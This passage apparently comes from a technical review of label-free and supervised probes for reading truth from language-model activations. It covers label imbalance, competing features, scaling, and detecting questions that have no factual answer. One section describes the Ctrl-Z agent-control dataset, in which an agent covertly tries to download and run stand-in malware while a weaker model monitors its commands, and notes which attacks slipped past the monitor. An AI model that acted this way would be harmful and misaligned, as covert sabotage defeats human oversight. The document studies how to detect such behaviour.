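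The professor's opinion can mislead label-free probes for the same reason that "Banana" and "Shed" can. The effect of agreeing with him changes sign from question to question, so subtracting the means does not remove it. The PCA probe picks up this effect if it is more salient than truth, and CCS has a similar bias because of its confidence term, which Schouten and Bloem analysed.

Prompting also lost accuracy, but here some of the loss may be reasonable. Someone who can pick the correct solution 68% of the time, and believes that professors are right 90% of the time, should trust the professor whenever they disagree. That person would be only 50% accurate on this dataset, because its professor is right half the time. A model can't learn from a zero-shot prompt that this professor is unreliable, but it could from a prompt with correctly labelled examples. Punctuation and tense are not evidence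 about arithmetic. They caused small losses, but these don't show how the methods would handle a formatting feature as salient as the professor.

Cluster normalisation had improved CCS by 21 points when Alice's opinion was in the prompt, but it did not appreciably help CCS or the PCA probe here. One likely reason is that Alice's opinion was always one of the same two words, so the prompts could form two clusters, whereas the professor's answer is a different number for every problem.

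### Political leaning and toxicity

LIAR, a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, already contains a competing feature. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. Canavan and colleagues asked about one or the other by ending the prompt with a claim that the statement is either politically left-wing or factually correct.

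When the prompt asked about politics, every method's predictions agreed better with the political labels than with the factual ones, as they should. When it asked about facts, the predictions of every label-free and easy-to-hard method except ensembles of PCA probes still agreed better with the political labels. The wording of the question evidently did not make factual correctness salient enough.

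A lack of knowledge may explain part of this failure. The wording of a statement often reveals the speaker's politics, but checking whether the statement is true may require a statistic or voting record that an 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned. If the model has not learned the relevant fact, no method can extract it, however salient truth is.

This explanation is less convincing for Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites. The model had to judge whether a comment was toxic or sexually explicit, and both can usually be recognised from the text. Yet when the model was asked about sexual explicitness, the predictions of every label-free and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped few-shot prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

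The exceptions were ensembles of PCA probes, which were not influenced by political leaning, and bootstrapping, which was not influenced by toxicity. Each was still influenced by the competing feature in the other dataset.

### Why label balance matters

Someone looking for rare errors or attacks will mostly have examples without any. This is a problem for CCS and the PCA probe because subtracting the means leaves a truth signal of 2(sᵢ − s̄)t in each pair, where s̄ is the average of the signs. If a share q of the correct answers is "Yes", s̄ is 2q − 1, and the variance of the signal is proportional to

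1 − s̄² = 4q(1 − q)

| Share of "Yes" answers | Variance of the truth signal, relative to balanced data |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

Competing features keep their full variance as long as they are balanced themselves. A feature with half as much variance as truth when the data are balanced would become more salient than truth before the imbalance between true and false statements reached 90 to 10.

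*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) measured the effect of imbalance on two datasets from the first benchmark by leaving out questions with one of the two answers. On IMDB film reviews, the accuracy and AUROC of CCS fell considerably once the imbalance reached 80 to 20. On RTE, the decline was smaller and became considerable at 90 to 10. CCS was surprisingly robust on some datasets, but the losses were consistently large enough to hamper its use without labels.

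Imbalance can also lower accuracy even when the probe has found the right direction. Suppose three pairs have raw differences of +3, −0.5 and −5.5 along the truth direction, so the correct answers are "Yes", "No" and "No". Subtracting their mean of −1 leaves +4, +0.5 and −4.5. The second answer is now wrong, so accuracy falls from 100% to 67%. The forum post gives a toy example with the same result.

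However, the AUROC is still 1, because subtracting a constant does not change the order of the scores. Canavan and colleagues used AUROC to measure the effect of imbalance, so imbalance can lower their scores only by leading training to a worse direction. Since AUROC also fell on IMDB, the CCS direction probably got worse there.

Even with labels, no classifier with a convex loss can learn to do better than chance when all the correct answers are the same. Canavan and colleagues note this in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a blog post about the 2026 experiments. Logistic regression has a convex loss. Its penalty for a true statement with score z = w·x + b is f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), and for a false statement it is f(−z). Because f curves upwards, its average over a group is at least its value at the group's average score.

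If every correct answer is "Yes", the true statements are the "Yes" halves and the false ones are the "No" halves. Each group's mean has been subtracted, so the average of w·x is zero in both. The average penalty is then at least f(b) for the true statements and f(−b) for the false ones, and these two average at least f(0) = log 2. A probe that always outputs 0.5 achieves this minimum. A "supervised ceiling" trained on such data is therefore not an upper limit on performance. The researchers also chose its sign using the test answers, as they did for random probes.

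### Training on nothing but wrong solutions

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in a GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. Compared with balanced training, CCS and the PCA probe did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions, but about as well or better when trained only on incorrect ones.

The second result is surprising because sᵢ − s̄ is zero for every pair when the solutions are all wrong or all right, so the truth signal should disappear in both cases.

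One possible explanation is that the probe depends on how the model judges each solution, which can vary even among solutions with the same label. A model that answers without reasoning will classify some wrong solutions as wrong and others as correct. Four wrong solutions might have raw differences of −5, −5, +1 and +1 along the truth direction. Subtracting their mean of −2 leaves −3, −3, +3 and +3, which is a strong signal for a label-free probe. Four correct solutions that the model classifies as correct might have differences of +4, +4, +5 and +5, which leave only −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5 after their mean is subtracted. If this explanation is right, the model's zero-shot scores should vary more among incorrect solutions than among correct ones.

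The result offers little reassurance to someone monitoring a system that usually works, because most of the available examples will be correct, and an imbalance toward correct examples is the harmful kind.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that one could label the training set roughly with a weak method such as zero-shot prompting and then resample it to restore the balance. They warn that this could run into the other two problems. Resampling would also need an accurate classifier. If 1% of the solutions are wrong and a classifier labels 70% of each kind correctly, only 2.3% of the solutions it marks as wrong would be wrong. Drawing half the training set from those and half from the rest would raise the share of wrong solutions from 1% to about 1.4%.

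### Safe and malicious commands

The more realistic test of imbalance uses Ctrl-Z, a dataset from research on controlling AI agents. Each example is a computer task followed by ten bash commands (instructions typed to an operating system). OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote most of the commands, either while doing the task honestly or while trying to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. After filtering, Canavan and colleagues had 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, and they used different tasks for training and testing. They varied the share of safe sequences in the training set between 50%, 99% and 100%.

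When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. It is trained on number comparisons, so the share of safe commands cannot affect it. On the 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.67, whereas CCS could reach 0.75 there with balanced training data. A probe trained on number comparisons can evidently help to detect malware, but not reliably.

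Even with balanced data, the label-free methods did not do well. Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to salient features unrelated to safety, such as length.

The way the data were made complicates the comparison with prompting. In the original experiments, Llama 3.1 8B monitored every command and scored it for suspiciousness. If the score was too high, the system requested a new command, and it could end a run after catching an attack. Canavan and colleagues kept only the successful attacks, which Llama 3.1 8B tended not to score as very suspicious. This puts that model at a disadvantage when it is prompted to judge the same attacks again. The prompt was also laid out as a chat, an unfamiliar format for a model without chat training.

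The data also contain a shortcut. When the monitor rejected all of GPT-4o mini's suggestions, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the command instead, which happened at least once in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that could only recognise commands written by Llama would rank a malicious sequence above a safe one 58% of the time and tie otherwise, for an AUROC of 0.79. After unbalanced training, every method except the easy-to-hard probe scored lower than this. There is no evidence that any method used the shortcut, but a supervised probe could learn it from its labels, so a high supervised score on this dataset would not show that the activations represent danger.

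### Confident answers to political questions

A method that scores every input will also score questions that have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this on the 70-billion-parameter model by mixing GSM8K solutions with political value claims (for example, that the right to bear arms should be recognised as fundamental to personal liberty). They used GPT-4o mini to remove anything that could be checked. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and value claims in between.

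To measure this, they compared how much the scores vary on each kind of question. Let G be the scores on GSM8K and P the scores on political claims, with means μ_G and μ_P. The relative confidence on GSM8K is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of maths and politics scores. If both sets of scores have the same distribution, the relative confidence is 0.5. If their means are equal but the variance is 4 for maths and 1 for politics, it is 2/2.5 = 0.8. If both variances are 1 but the means are 4 apart, it falls to 0.5/5 = 0.1, because the scores mainly separate maths from politics.

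Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.6. When the means are equal, a relative confidence of 0.6 means the standard deviation is only 1.22 times as large on maths as on politics. Someone who accepted only confident answers would therefore have accepted many political opinions as facts.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to separate maths from politics, presumably by detecting the combination of subject and answer, as it had with "Banana" and "Shed". Bootstrapped prompting ranked maths solutions well, but it was also confident about politics, and Canavan and colleagues found that it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. Bootstrapping looks for a consistent pattern in the model's own answers, and a political position can provide such a pattern.

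The supervised probe did well on this test, but the researchers had trained it to output 0.5 for political claims, which requires knowing in advance which questions have no answer. They also included political claims marked "indeterminate" as examples in the few-shot prompt with correct labels. The other methods had no such option. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probes for simple facts also improved greatly when the training data included statements labelled "neither".

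Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic. Maths solutions and political opinions look so different that they are easy to separate, which may be why CCS did so. The prompt could also have encouraged opinions, since it ended with "I think this claim is", and agreeing or disagreeing is a natural way to continue after a political claim. Difficult factual questions in the same format as easy ones would better test whether a method can detect questions the model cannot answer.

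### Combining probes

Canavan and colleagues also tried to fix the label-free methods. One idea was to train a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and the supervised loss on number comparisons. The CCS loss should favour directions that matter in the hard task, while the labelled comparisons should rule out directions unrelated to truth. The comparisons also determine the probe's sign without labels for the hard task.

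The other idea was an ensemble, which adds up the scores of many probes. Even if the most salient direction has nothing to do with truth, one of the next hundred might. The researchers used 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or the first principal components of the contrast-pair differences, and weighted them in two ways:

- In consensus weighting, the probes join the ensemble one at a time. A probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise.
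- In easy-to-hard weighting, a probe's weight is proportional to exp((A − 0.5)/0.1), where A is its AUROC on number comparisons.

Consensus weighting uses no labels, but it cannot favor truth over another feature. If most of the probes partly track political leaning, so will their consensus. Easy-to-hard weighting does favor truth, though not very strongly. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe with an AUROC of 0.5, but if the other 127 probes in an ensemble are all at 0.5, the better probe still has only 30% of the total weight.

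These combinations only sometimes did better than the methods they were built from. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods to follow factual correctness on LIAR, but they failed on Civil Comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, the PCA ensemble with easy-to-hard weighting ranked the maths solutions less well than other methods did. The researchers also tried rescaling the probes so that those with the most variable scores would not dominate the sum. This made the ensembles worse when the professor's opinion was in the prompt.

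They did not test fine-tuning, which had produced the best label-free results on GSM8K in the ICM work. They also did not test more sophisticated consistency checks or models that might deliberately interfere with the methods.

Choosing a method is also difficult because the best one varied by dataset. PCA ensembles were best at avoiding the competing feature on LIAR, and bootstrapped prompting was best at this on Civil Comments. The easy-to-hard probe was the most accurate on unbalanced bash commands with the larger model. The researchers had correct answers to test the methods against, but someone who needs a label-free method would not, and might not notice that the chosen method had failed. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using a label-free method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would overlook.

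## How many labels a supervised probe needs

With 300 labelled questions like those the probe will judge, logistic regression is usually the better choice. With ten, a label-free probe can be more accurate if truth is the largest difference between the halves of its contrast pairs, and the labels are then most useful for choosing its sign. With 30, the better method depends on the task. In the first benchmark, logistic regression beat CCS with up to 600 labels per dataset, which gives only an upper bound on how many labels it needs to do so.

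### CCS with very few pairs

Burns and colleagues also trained CCS on k unlabelled contrast pairs, with k = 1, 2, 4 and more. For each model and dataset, they used the prompt wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy, drew k pairs at random 32 times, and tested the probes on all the wordings. CCS improved with more pairs, but it often did well with very few, and sometimes with one. The results varied a lot between datasets.

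The experiment must have used more data than a single pair, because subtracting the mean of one "Yes" half from itself leaves only zeros. The means presumably came from a larger set of unlabelled questions. The experiment also used some labels, because finding the wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy and choosing the probe's sign both require the right answers. In tests by Fry and colleagues, even random probes averaged 64% with the better sign. Burns and colleagues did not report logistic regression on equally small samples, so their curves don't show how many labels it needs to outperform CCS.

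### Learning curves with labels

A supervised probe trained on a handful of labels can do little better than chance, though a better prompt can partly make up for the lack of labels. In *Prompt-Augmented Linear Probing* (2022), ordinary linear probes trained on four labelled film reviews per class were right only 50–60% of the time, while few-shot prompting with as many examples exceeded 90%. Putting the text into a prompt template improved the probes by about 5 points on average across tasks, and so did adding worked examples. Some of the improved probes beat few-shot prompting.

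Very small samples also give erratic results. *CHAIR* (2025) trained a truth classifier with only seven parameters on 1 to 20 TruthfulQA questions, 50 times for each sample size. Many classifiers trained on a few questions beat the baseline, but a sizeable group fell well below it because they learned a bad rule from the sampled questions. This group shrank as the number of questions grew. A linear probe on a large model has thousands of weights, so it can learn many more bad rules.

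A supervised probe trained on ten examples per dataset can still use thousands of labels in total. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained supervised probes on up to 41 datasets and tested them on other kinds of task. Ten examples per dataset, or 410 labels across all 41, worked about as well as 800 per dataset, and the probes reached around 70% accuracy on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The researchers also used 100 labelled validation examples per dataset, about 4,100 in total, to choose which parts of the model to read.

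The variety of the labels mattered more than their number. When Liu and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA alone, its accuracy was 82.3% on that dataset but only 54.4% on eight others, where prompting the model reached 63.3%. Labels from the target dataset helped most. Adding them to the varied training data raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 69.2% to 79.1%, but that of difference-in-means only from 70.5% to 71.6%.

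Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured the effect of variety directly, though for concepts other than truth. The probes were trained on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that followed the user's instruction. When the training and test conversations were of the same kind, probes for all three concepts achieved half of the possible improvement within a median of 7 to 11 examples. Across all learning curves, most of which used mixed training sets, the median was 22 for high stakes and harm but 164 for instruction following, evidently because examples of one way to disobey an instruction teach a probe little about the others.

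These counts also exclude the 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations per concept that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training. Someone with only 30 labels would have to set some aside for validation or train without it.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect dishonest replies from Llama 3.3 70B, assuming that honest replies are plentiful and dishonest ones rare. With 1 to 10 dishonest examples, using 340 honest ones instead of an equal number raised AUROC by an average of 0.055 for the five best probes. With 50 to 150 dishonest examples, the gain was only 0.007. Extra examples of the common class therefore help mainly when the other class is very small. Contrast pairs avoid this shortage, since every labelled question provides one true and one false statement.

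### An idealised calculation

A simple model shows how labelled and unlabelled data trade off. The calculation is our own illustration, apart from the formula for PCA. Suppose that the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair, after subtracting the means, is

x = yμ + noise

Here y is +1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", and the two are equally common. The vector μ is the truth direction, and the noise has a variance of 1 in each of d dimensions. The strength of the truth signal is s = |μ|². If c is the cosine of the angle between a probe's direction and μ, the probe's accuracy is Φ(c√s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 4, even a probe aligned exactly with μ is only 97.7% accurate.

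With n labels, we can multiply each x by its y and average the results. This is the difference-in-means probe, which makes the best use of labels when the noise is equal in all directions. The average is μ plus leftover noise with a squared length of about d/n, so

c² = s / (s + d/n) = 1 / (1 + d/(ns))

Without labels, PCA has to find μ as the direction of greatest variance. Statisticians call this setting the spiked covariance model, because one direction has a variance of 1 + s and all the others have a variance of 1. For N unlabelled pairs, the standard result, which Feng (2026) gives in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, is

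c² = (1 − d/(Ns²)) / (1 + d/(Ns))

This reaches zero at N = d/s². With fewer pairs, chance variation in some other direction is larger than the variation due to truth, and PCA finds essentially none of the truth direction. *Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information* (2016) describes the same threshold for very large samples and dimensions. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) explains that the change is gradual in finite data.

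The table gives the accuracy in percent for d = 1000, assuming that PCA has the right sign.

| Number of questions | Labelled, s = 4 | Unlabelled, s = 4 | Labelled, s = 1 | Unlabelled, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 50 | 54 | 50 |
| 30 | 74 | 50 | 57 | 50 |
| 100 | 86 | 74 | 62 | 50 |
| 300 | 93 | 91 | 68 | 50 |
| 600 | 95 | 94 | 73 | 50 |

For the same number of questions, labels always help. The label-free probe can win only because unlabelled questions are easier to get. With s = 4, 600 unlabelled questions give 94% accuracy, while 32 labelled ones give 75%. Setting the two formulas equal shows how many labels would match N unlabelled questions:

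n = (N − d/s²) · s/(s + 1)

N = 600 unlabelled questions are equivalent to (600 − 62.5) × 0.8 = 430 labels. The first 62.5 contribute nothing, and each one after that is equivalent to 0.8 labels. With s = 1, the first 1,000 contribute nothing, and each one after that is equivalent to half a label.

### Adding a stronger feature

Now suppose that the differences also contain a feature unrelated to truth:

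x = yμ + zν + noise

Here z is +1 or −1 at random, ν is at right angles to μ, and |ν|² = 9, compared with 4 for truth. The direction of greatest variance is now ν, so with enough data PCA finds ν almost exactly and scores 50% on truth. More unlabelled questions cannot help, because they only make the estimate of ν more precise.

A supervised probe can still learn from few labels when the activations contain a distracting feature ν that is unrelated to the label. Multiplying each activation x by its label y (+1 or −1) and averaging the results cancels most of ν, because it appears with a plus sign about as often as with a minus sign. With 32 labels, the distracting feature lowers accuracy only from 75% to about 74%, and with 430 labels accuracy is still about 94%. The experiment with "Banana" and "Shed" on Mistral-7B had a similar result.

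Whether 30 labels are better than 600 unlabelled questions depends on whether truth is the strongest feature, which the unlabelled questions alone do not show.

### How real activations differ from the model

The model spreads noise evenly over 1,000 dimensions, but in real activations a few directions account for much of the variation. The accuracy of random probes gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With d = 1000 and s = 4, a random probe with the better sign would average 52%. Fry and colleagues measured 64%, which the model would give only if the noise were spread over about 18 dimensions. In that case, ten labels would give about 95% accuracy and a single pair with the right sign about 80%, which could explain why CCS sometimes works with one pair. The estimate is crude because the 64% is an average over very different datasets, but it suggests that the table understates accuracy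 for small samples on easy tasks.

Logistic regression also has an advantage over difference-in-means when some directions are noisier than others, because with enough labels it can identify the noisy directions and give them little weight.

The model also assumes that μ is the same for every question. If the truth direction differs between tasks, labels from one task may not help with another, as in the TruthfulQA experiment. The model also leaves out questions whose answers the language model doesn't know, and more labels can't supply that knowledge.

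### Adding a few labels to a label-free probe

Choosing a probe's sign requires fewer labels than any other use of them. If a probe separates true from false with 94% accuracy, taking the sign that gets most of three labelled questions right gives the correct sign 99% of the time. If its accuracy is only 60%, the same method with 31 labels still gives the wrong sign about one time in eight, and with the wrong sign the probe is right only 40% of the time.

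Labels can also identify which of several unsupervised directions corresponds to truth. In the model with a stronger feature, truth is the second principal component, and 600 unlabelled questions are enough to find a version of it that is 94% accurate. On 32 labelled questions, this component would get about 30 right and the first component about 16, so the labels are enough to choose between them. Using the labels this way gives 94% accuracy, compared with 74% for a probe trained on the same labels alone.

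In Schouten and Bloem's results on Llama 2, the second component was sometimes far more accurate than the first, and a few labels would have been enough to choose correctly between them. Searching through many directions is riskier. Among 100 directions unrelated to truth, there is about an even chance that at least one gets 24 or more of 32 questions right when its sign is chosen to fit the labels.

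A more ambitious approach is to use the labelled examples to label the rest. Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, applied this to answers written by language models:

1. Learn a vector that, when added to the activations at a middle layer, makes the labelled true and false answers form separate clusters at the last layer.
2. Give the unlabelled answers provisional labels according to the clusters, keeping the same proportion of true answers as in the labelled set.
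3. Add the 128 answers with the most confident labels to the training data and train again.

The table gives AUROC in percent for Llama 3.1 8B. "Few labels" means 32 for TruthfulQA and 64 for the other datasets.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66.4 | 60.1 | 77.1 | 62.6 |
| Few labels, no added vector | 52.2 | 50.8 | 54.1 | 50.8 |
| Few labels, added vector | 80.9 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 71.2 |
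| Few labels, added vector, unlabelled answers | 84.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 76.1 |
| All answers labelled, added vector | 85.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.0 |

Using unlabelled answers closed 50% to 72% of the gap between training with few labels and training with all of them. The unlabelled answers did not help reliably without the added vector, because a classifier close to chance gives them poor provisional labels. The full method did noticeably worse on TruthfulQA when it had only eight labels.

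The first two rows almost directly answer the question about 30 labels, and CCS does better on all four datasets. However, the few-label classifier without the vector only compares an answer's last-layer activations with those of typical true and false answers, so logistic regression on a better layer might have beaten CCS. Park and colleagues also set aside 100 question-answer pairs for validation, which are not included in the 32 labels.

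Weak labels are useful only when correct ones are scarce. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B first on weak labels from a much smaller model and then on correct labels. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10, and looked for the best mix at each budget. The accuracies are averages over three datasets.

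| Budget | Accuracy (%) | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 | 100% |
| $65 | 70 | 100% |
| $257 | 77 | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82 | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87 | 0% |

Putting two weakly labelled examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same budget. The amounts do not carry over to linear probes, which have far fewer weights to fit and should need fewer labels. But a label-free probe could supply the weak labels at almost no cost per question. Its mistakes may be more harmful than those of the small model, which Mallen and Belrose trained on 8,000 correct labels for the same task. If the probe has found political leaning instead of truth, its errors will be systematic, and training on the few correct labels will have to reverse what the model learned from the wrong ones.

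## How the gaps change with model size

Supervised probes are already accurate on small models, while larger models tend to answer simple factual questions better when prompted, so the supervised probes' lead over prompting shrinks as models grow. The trend for unsupervised probes is less clear because few experiments score them separately at several sizes of the same model.

The best evidence about size comes from comparing models in the same family, such as the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5. These are usually built in much the same way, so size is the main difference between them. Models from different families also differ in architecture and training, and either can change the gaps more than size does.

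### The 2022 benchmark supports no scaling law

The six models that Burns and colleagues tested come from different families or had different training. Three of them, T5, UnifiedQA and T0, have the same architecture and 11 billion parameters each, and differ only in their training data. Yet CCS's lead over calibrated prompting differed by more than 25 points between T5 and T0. Anyone fitting a line through all six models would attribute some of this variation to size.

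*Cognitive Dissonance* also reports mixed results for GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The supervised probe's average lead over zero-shot prompting was 5.4 points on GPT2-XL and 8.6 on GPT-J. Nearly all of the increase came from CREAK, where prompting performed at chance on both models but the probe did better on GPT-J. The gap can therefore grow with model size when prompting fails at both sizes.

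### Simple facts at two sizes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models, which allows better comparisons. The scores below are Matthews correlations averaged over their statements about cities, drugs and words. The supervised probe is the three-label SVM.

| Model | Zero-shot | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B, base | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B, base | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, chat | 0.35 | 0.89 |
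| Qwen-2.5 14B, chat | 0.56 | 0.91 |

Doubling the model size reduced the probe's lead over prompting from 0.55 to 0.47 for the base models and from 0.54 to 0.35 for the chat models. Almost all of the change came from better answers to the prompts. The probe had little room to improve on cities, where it scored at least 0.96 on every Qwen model. On drugs, where it had more room, it rose only from 0.81 to 0.85 for the chat models, while prompting rose from 0.33 to 0.52.

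The lead also shrank from the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B to that of Llama 3.1 8B, and from Gemma 7B to Gemma 2 9B. These pairs are less informative because the two models also come from different releases. For Gemma, the newer training may well matter more than the 2 billion extra parameters.

### Quirky models at eight sizes and makes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, covered a much wider range of model sizes, making quirky models from six sizes of Pythia (410 million to 12 billion parameters), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In the hardest test, where probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the probes recovered a larger share of the gap when the base model was more capable.

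That trend is an average over seven kinds of probe, five of them supervised, so it does not show whether the unsupervised probes kept up with the supervised ones. For individual methods, Mallen and colleagues report an average over all the models and separate scores for Mistral 7B. A method that recovers 0% has the same AUROC as a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which stands in for the model's own output. For Mistral, 0% is an AUROC of 0.56 and 100% is 0.95. CCS recovered 67% of that difference, for an AUROC of 0.82, and logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 87%, for 0.90. Averaged over all the models, CCS scored about 0.71 and logistic regression about 0.79. Both methods did better on Mistral, but the difference between them stayed at 0.07 to 0.08.

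The wording of the prompts had a much larger effect. When the researchers replaced Mistral's single prompt format with a mixture of at least ten, the share recovered by CCS fell from 67% to about zero, while the share recovered by logistic regression fell only from 87% to 83%. The supervised probe's lead grew from 0.08 to 0.31. Any trend with model size could look quite different under another set of prompts.

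The way the researchers fine-tuned the quirky models might also contribute to the trend. They used LoRA, which adds a small adjustment to each weight matrix instead of changing every entry freely. For a d × d matrix, the adjustment had 16d parameters, equal to 1.6% of the matrix's entries in the smallest Pythia model (d = 1,024) and 0.3% in the largest (d = 5,120). Larger models may have kept more of their original representation of truth because fine-tuning had proportionally fewer parameters with which to overwrite it. This effect is probably modest, since full fine-tuning reduced the average recovered share only from 56% to 53%.

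### ICM at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Wen and colleagues found that, on TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than training on true labels when both used the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and about as well when both used the 70-billion-parameter one. They concluded that the method works better the more capable the pretrained model is.

The consistency rule weakens this conclusion because it leaked information about the true labels. Under this rule, being sure of one answer is enough to get the others right, so a larger model's labels could improve sharply even if it judged individual answers only slightly better.

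Their CCS scores cannot show a trend with size either, because the tasks changed along with the model.

### The gaps side by side

The next table shows these results and one from Laurito and colleagues. Gaps for quirky models are in AUROC and those for cities, drugs and words are in Matthews correlation, both multiplied by 100. The others are in percentage points of accuracy. Only gaps from the same experiment are directly comparable. The label-free method is always CCS, and an empty cell means the experiment has no such score. The last three rows have no supervised gap because the reference was a fine-tuned model, not a probe.

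| Experiment | Model | Label-free minus zero-shot | Supervised minus label-free | Supervised minus zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 benchmark | RoBERTa | −2.2 | 17.7 | 15.5 |
| 2022 benchmark | DeBERTa | 2.2 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 2022 benchmark | GPT-J | 5.7 | 16.4 | 22.1 |
| 2022 benchmark | T5 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 25.8 |
| 2022 benchmark | UnifiedQA | 1.7 | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| 2022 benchmark | T0 | −12.9 | 12.9 | 0.0 |
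| BoolQ, SciQ and CREAK | GPT2-XL | | | 5.4 |
| BoolQ, SciQ and CREAK | GPT-J | | | 8.6 |
| Quirky models | Average | 18 | 7 | 26 |
| Quirky models | Mistral 7B | 26 | 8 | 34 |
| Cities, drugs and words | Llama 3.2 3B, base | | | 80 |
| Cities, drugs and words | Llama 3.2 3B, chat | | | 58 |
| Cities, drugs and words | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | | | 53 |
| Cities, drugs and words | Mistral 7B, base | | | 89 |
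| Cities, drugs and words | Mistral 7B, chat | | | 71 |
| Cities, drugs and words | Gemma 7B, base | | | 79 |
| Cities, drugs and words | Gemma 7B, chat | | | 56 |
| Cities, drugs and words | Gemma 2 9B, base | | | 60 |
| Cities, drugs and words | Gemma 2 9B, chat | | | 47 |
| Cities, drugs and words | Qwen-2.5 7B, base | | | 55 |
| Cities, drugs and words | Qwen-2.5 7B, chat | | | 54 |
| Cities, drugs and words | Qwen-2.5 14B, base | | | 47 |
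| Cities, drugs and words | Qwen-2.5 14B, chat | | | 35 |
| CommonClaim, default prompt | Mistral 7B | −6 | 15 | 9 |
| School maths | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | | |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | | |
| Alpaca | Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | | |

The table has no label-free scores for the same task at two sizes of one model family. It therefore supports a tentative claim about supervised probes and prompting, but no claim about whether label-free probes get better or worse relative to the other methods as a model grows.

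### Do larger models represent truth more linearly?

If larger models represent truth as a clearer direction, both supervised and unsupervised probes should improve. Unsupervised probes should improve more, because they have no labels and depend on truth standing out from other features.

The best direct evidence comes from Marks and Tegmark, who plotted the activations of Llama 2 along the directions of greatest variance. They combined statements of the form "x is larger than y" with others of the form "x is smaller than y":

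- In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty".
- In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for the two forms.
- In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in the same direction for both forms.

This matters for contrast pairs made from the two forms, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". Suppose x is the larger number. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the true statement lies at +v along the prominent direction, and so does the false one, because the direction is reversed for that form. Their difference is zero, so a label-free probe can't use this direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the false statement lies at −v and the difference is 2v. CCS still worked on number comparisons in the 13-billion-parameter model, so it must have found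 a less prominent direction there.

Transfer between subjects also improves with model size. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained their sAwMIL probe on statements about cities and tested it on statements about drugs and words. The table gives the probe's average score on the two new subjects.

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B (base), Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | 0.60 | 0.78 |
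| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The same probe scored at least 0.95 on new statements about cities with all eight models. So even the smallest models had a direction that worked within one subject, while the larger ones also had directions that worked across subjects. All these scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers report the best layer for each test subject. A probe trained on number comparisons also did much better on Canavan and colleagues' bash commands with the 70-billion-parameter Llama than with the 8-billion-parameter one.

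The best token to probe may change with model size. Marks and Tegmark found that Llama 2 models represent information about a whole statement at its closing punctuation, but that in the largest model this depends more on context. An experimenter who probes the full stop in every model could therefore mistake a change in where the information is for a change in how well the model represents it.

### Does instruction tuning remove the advantage of probes?

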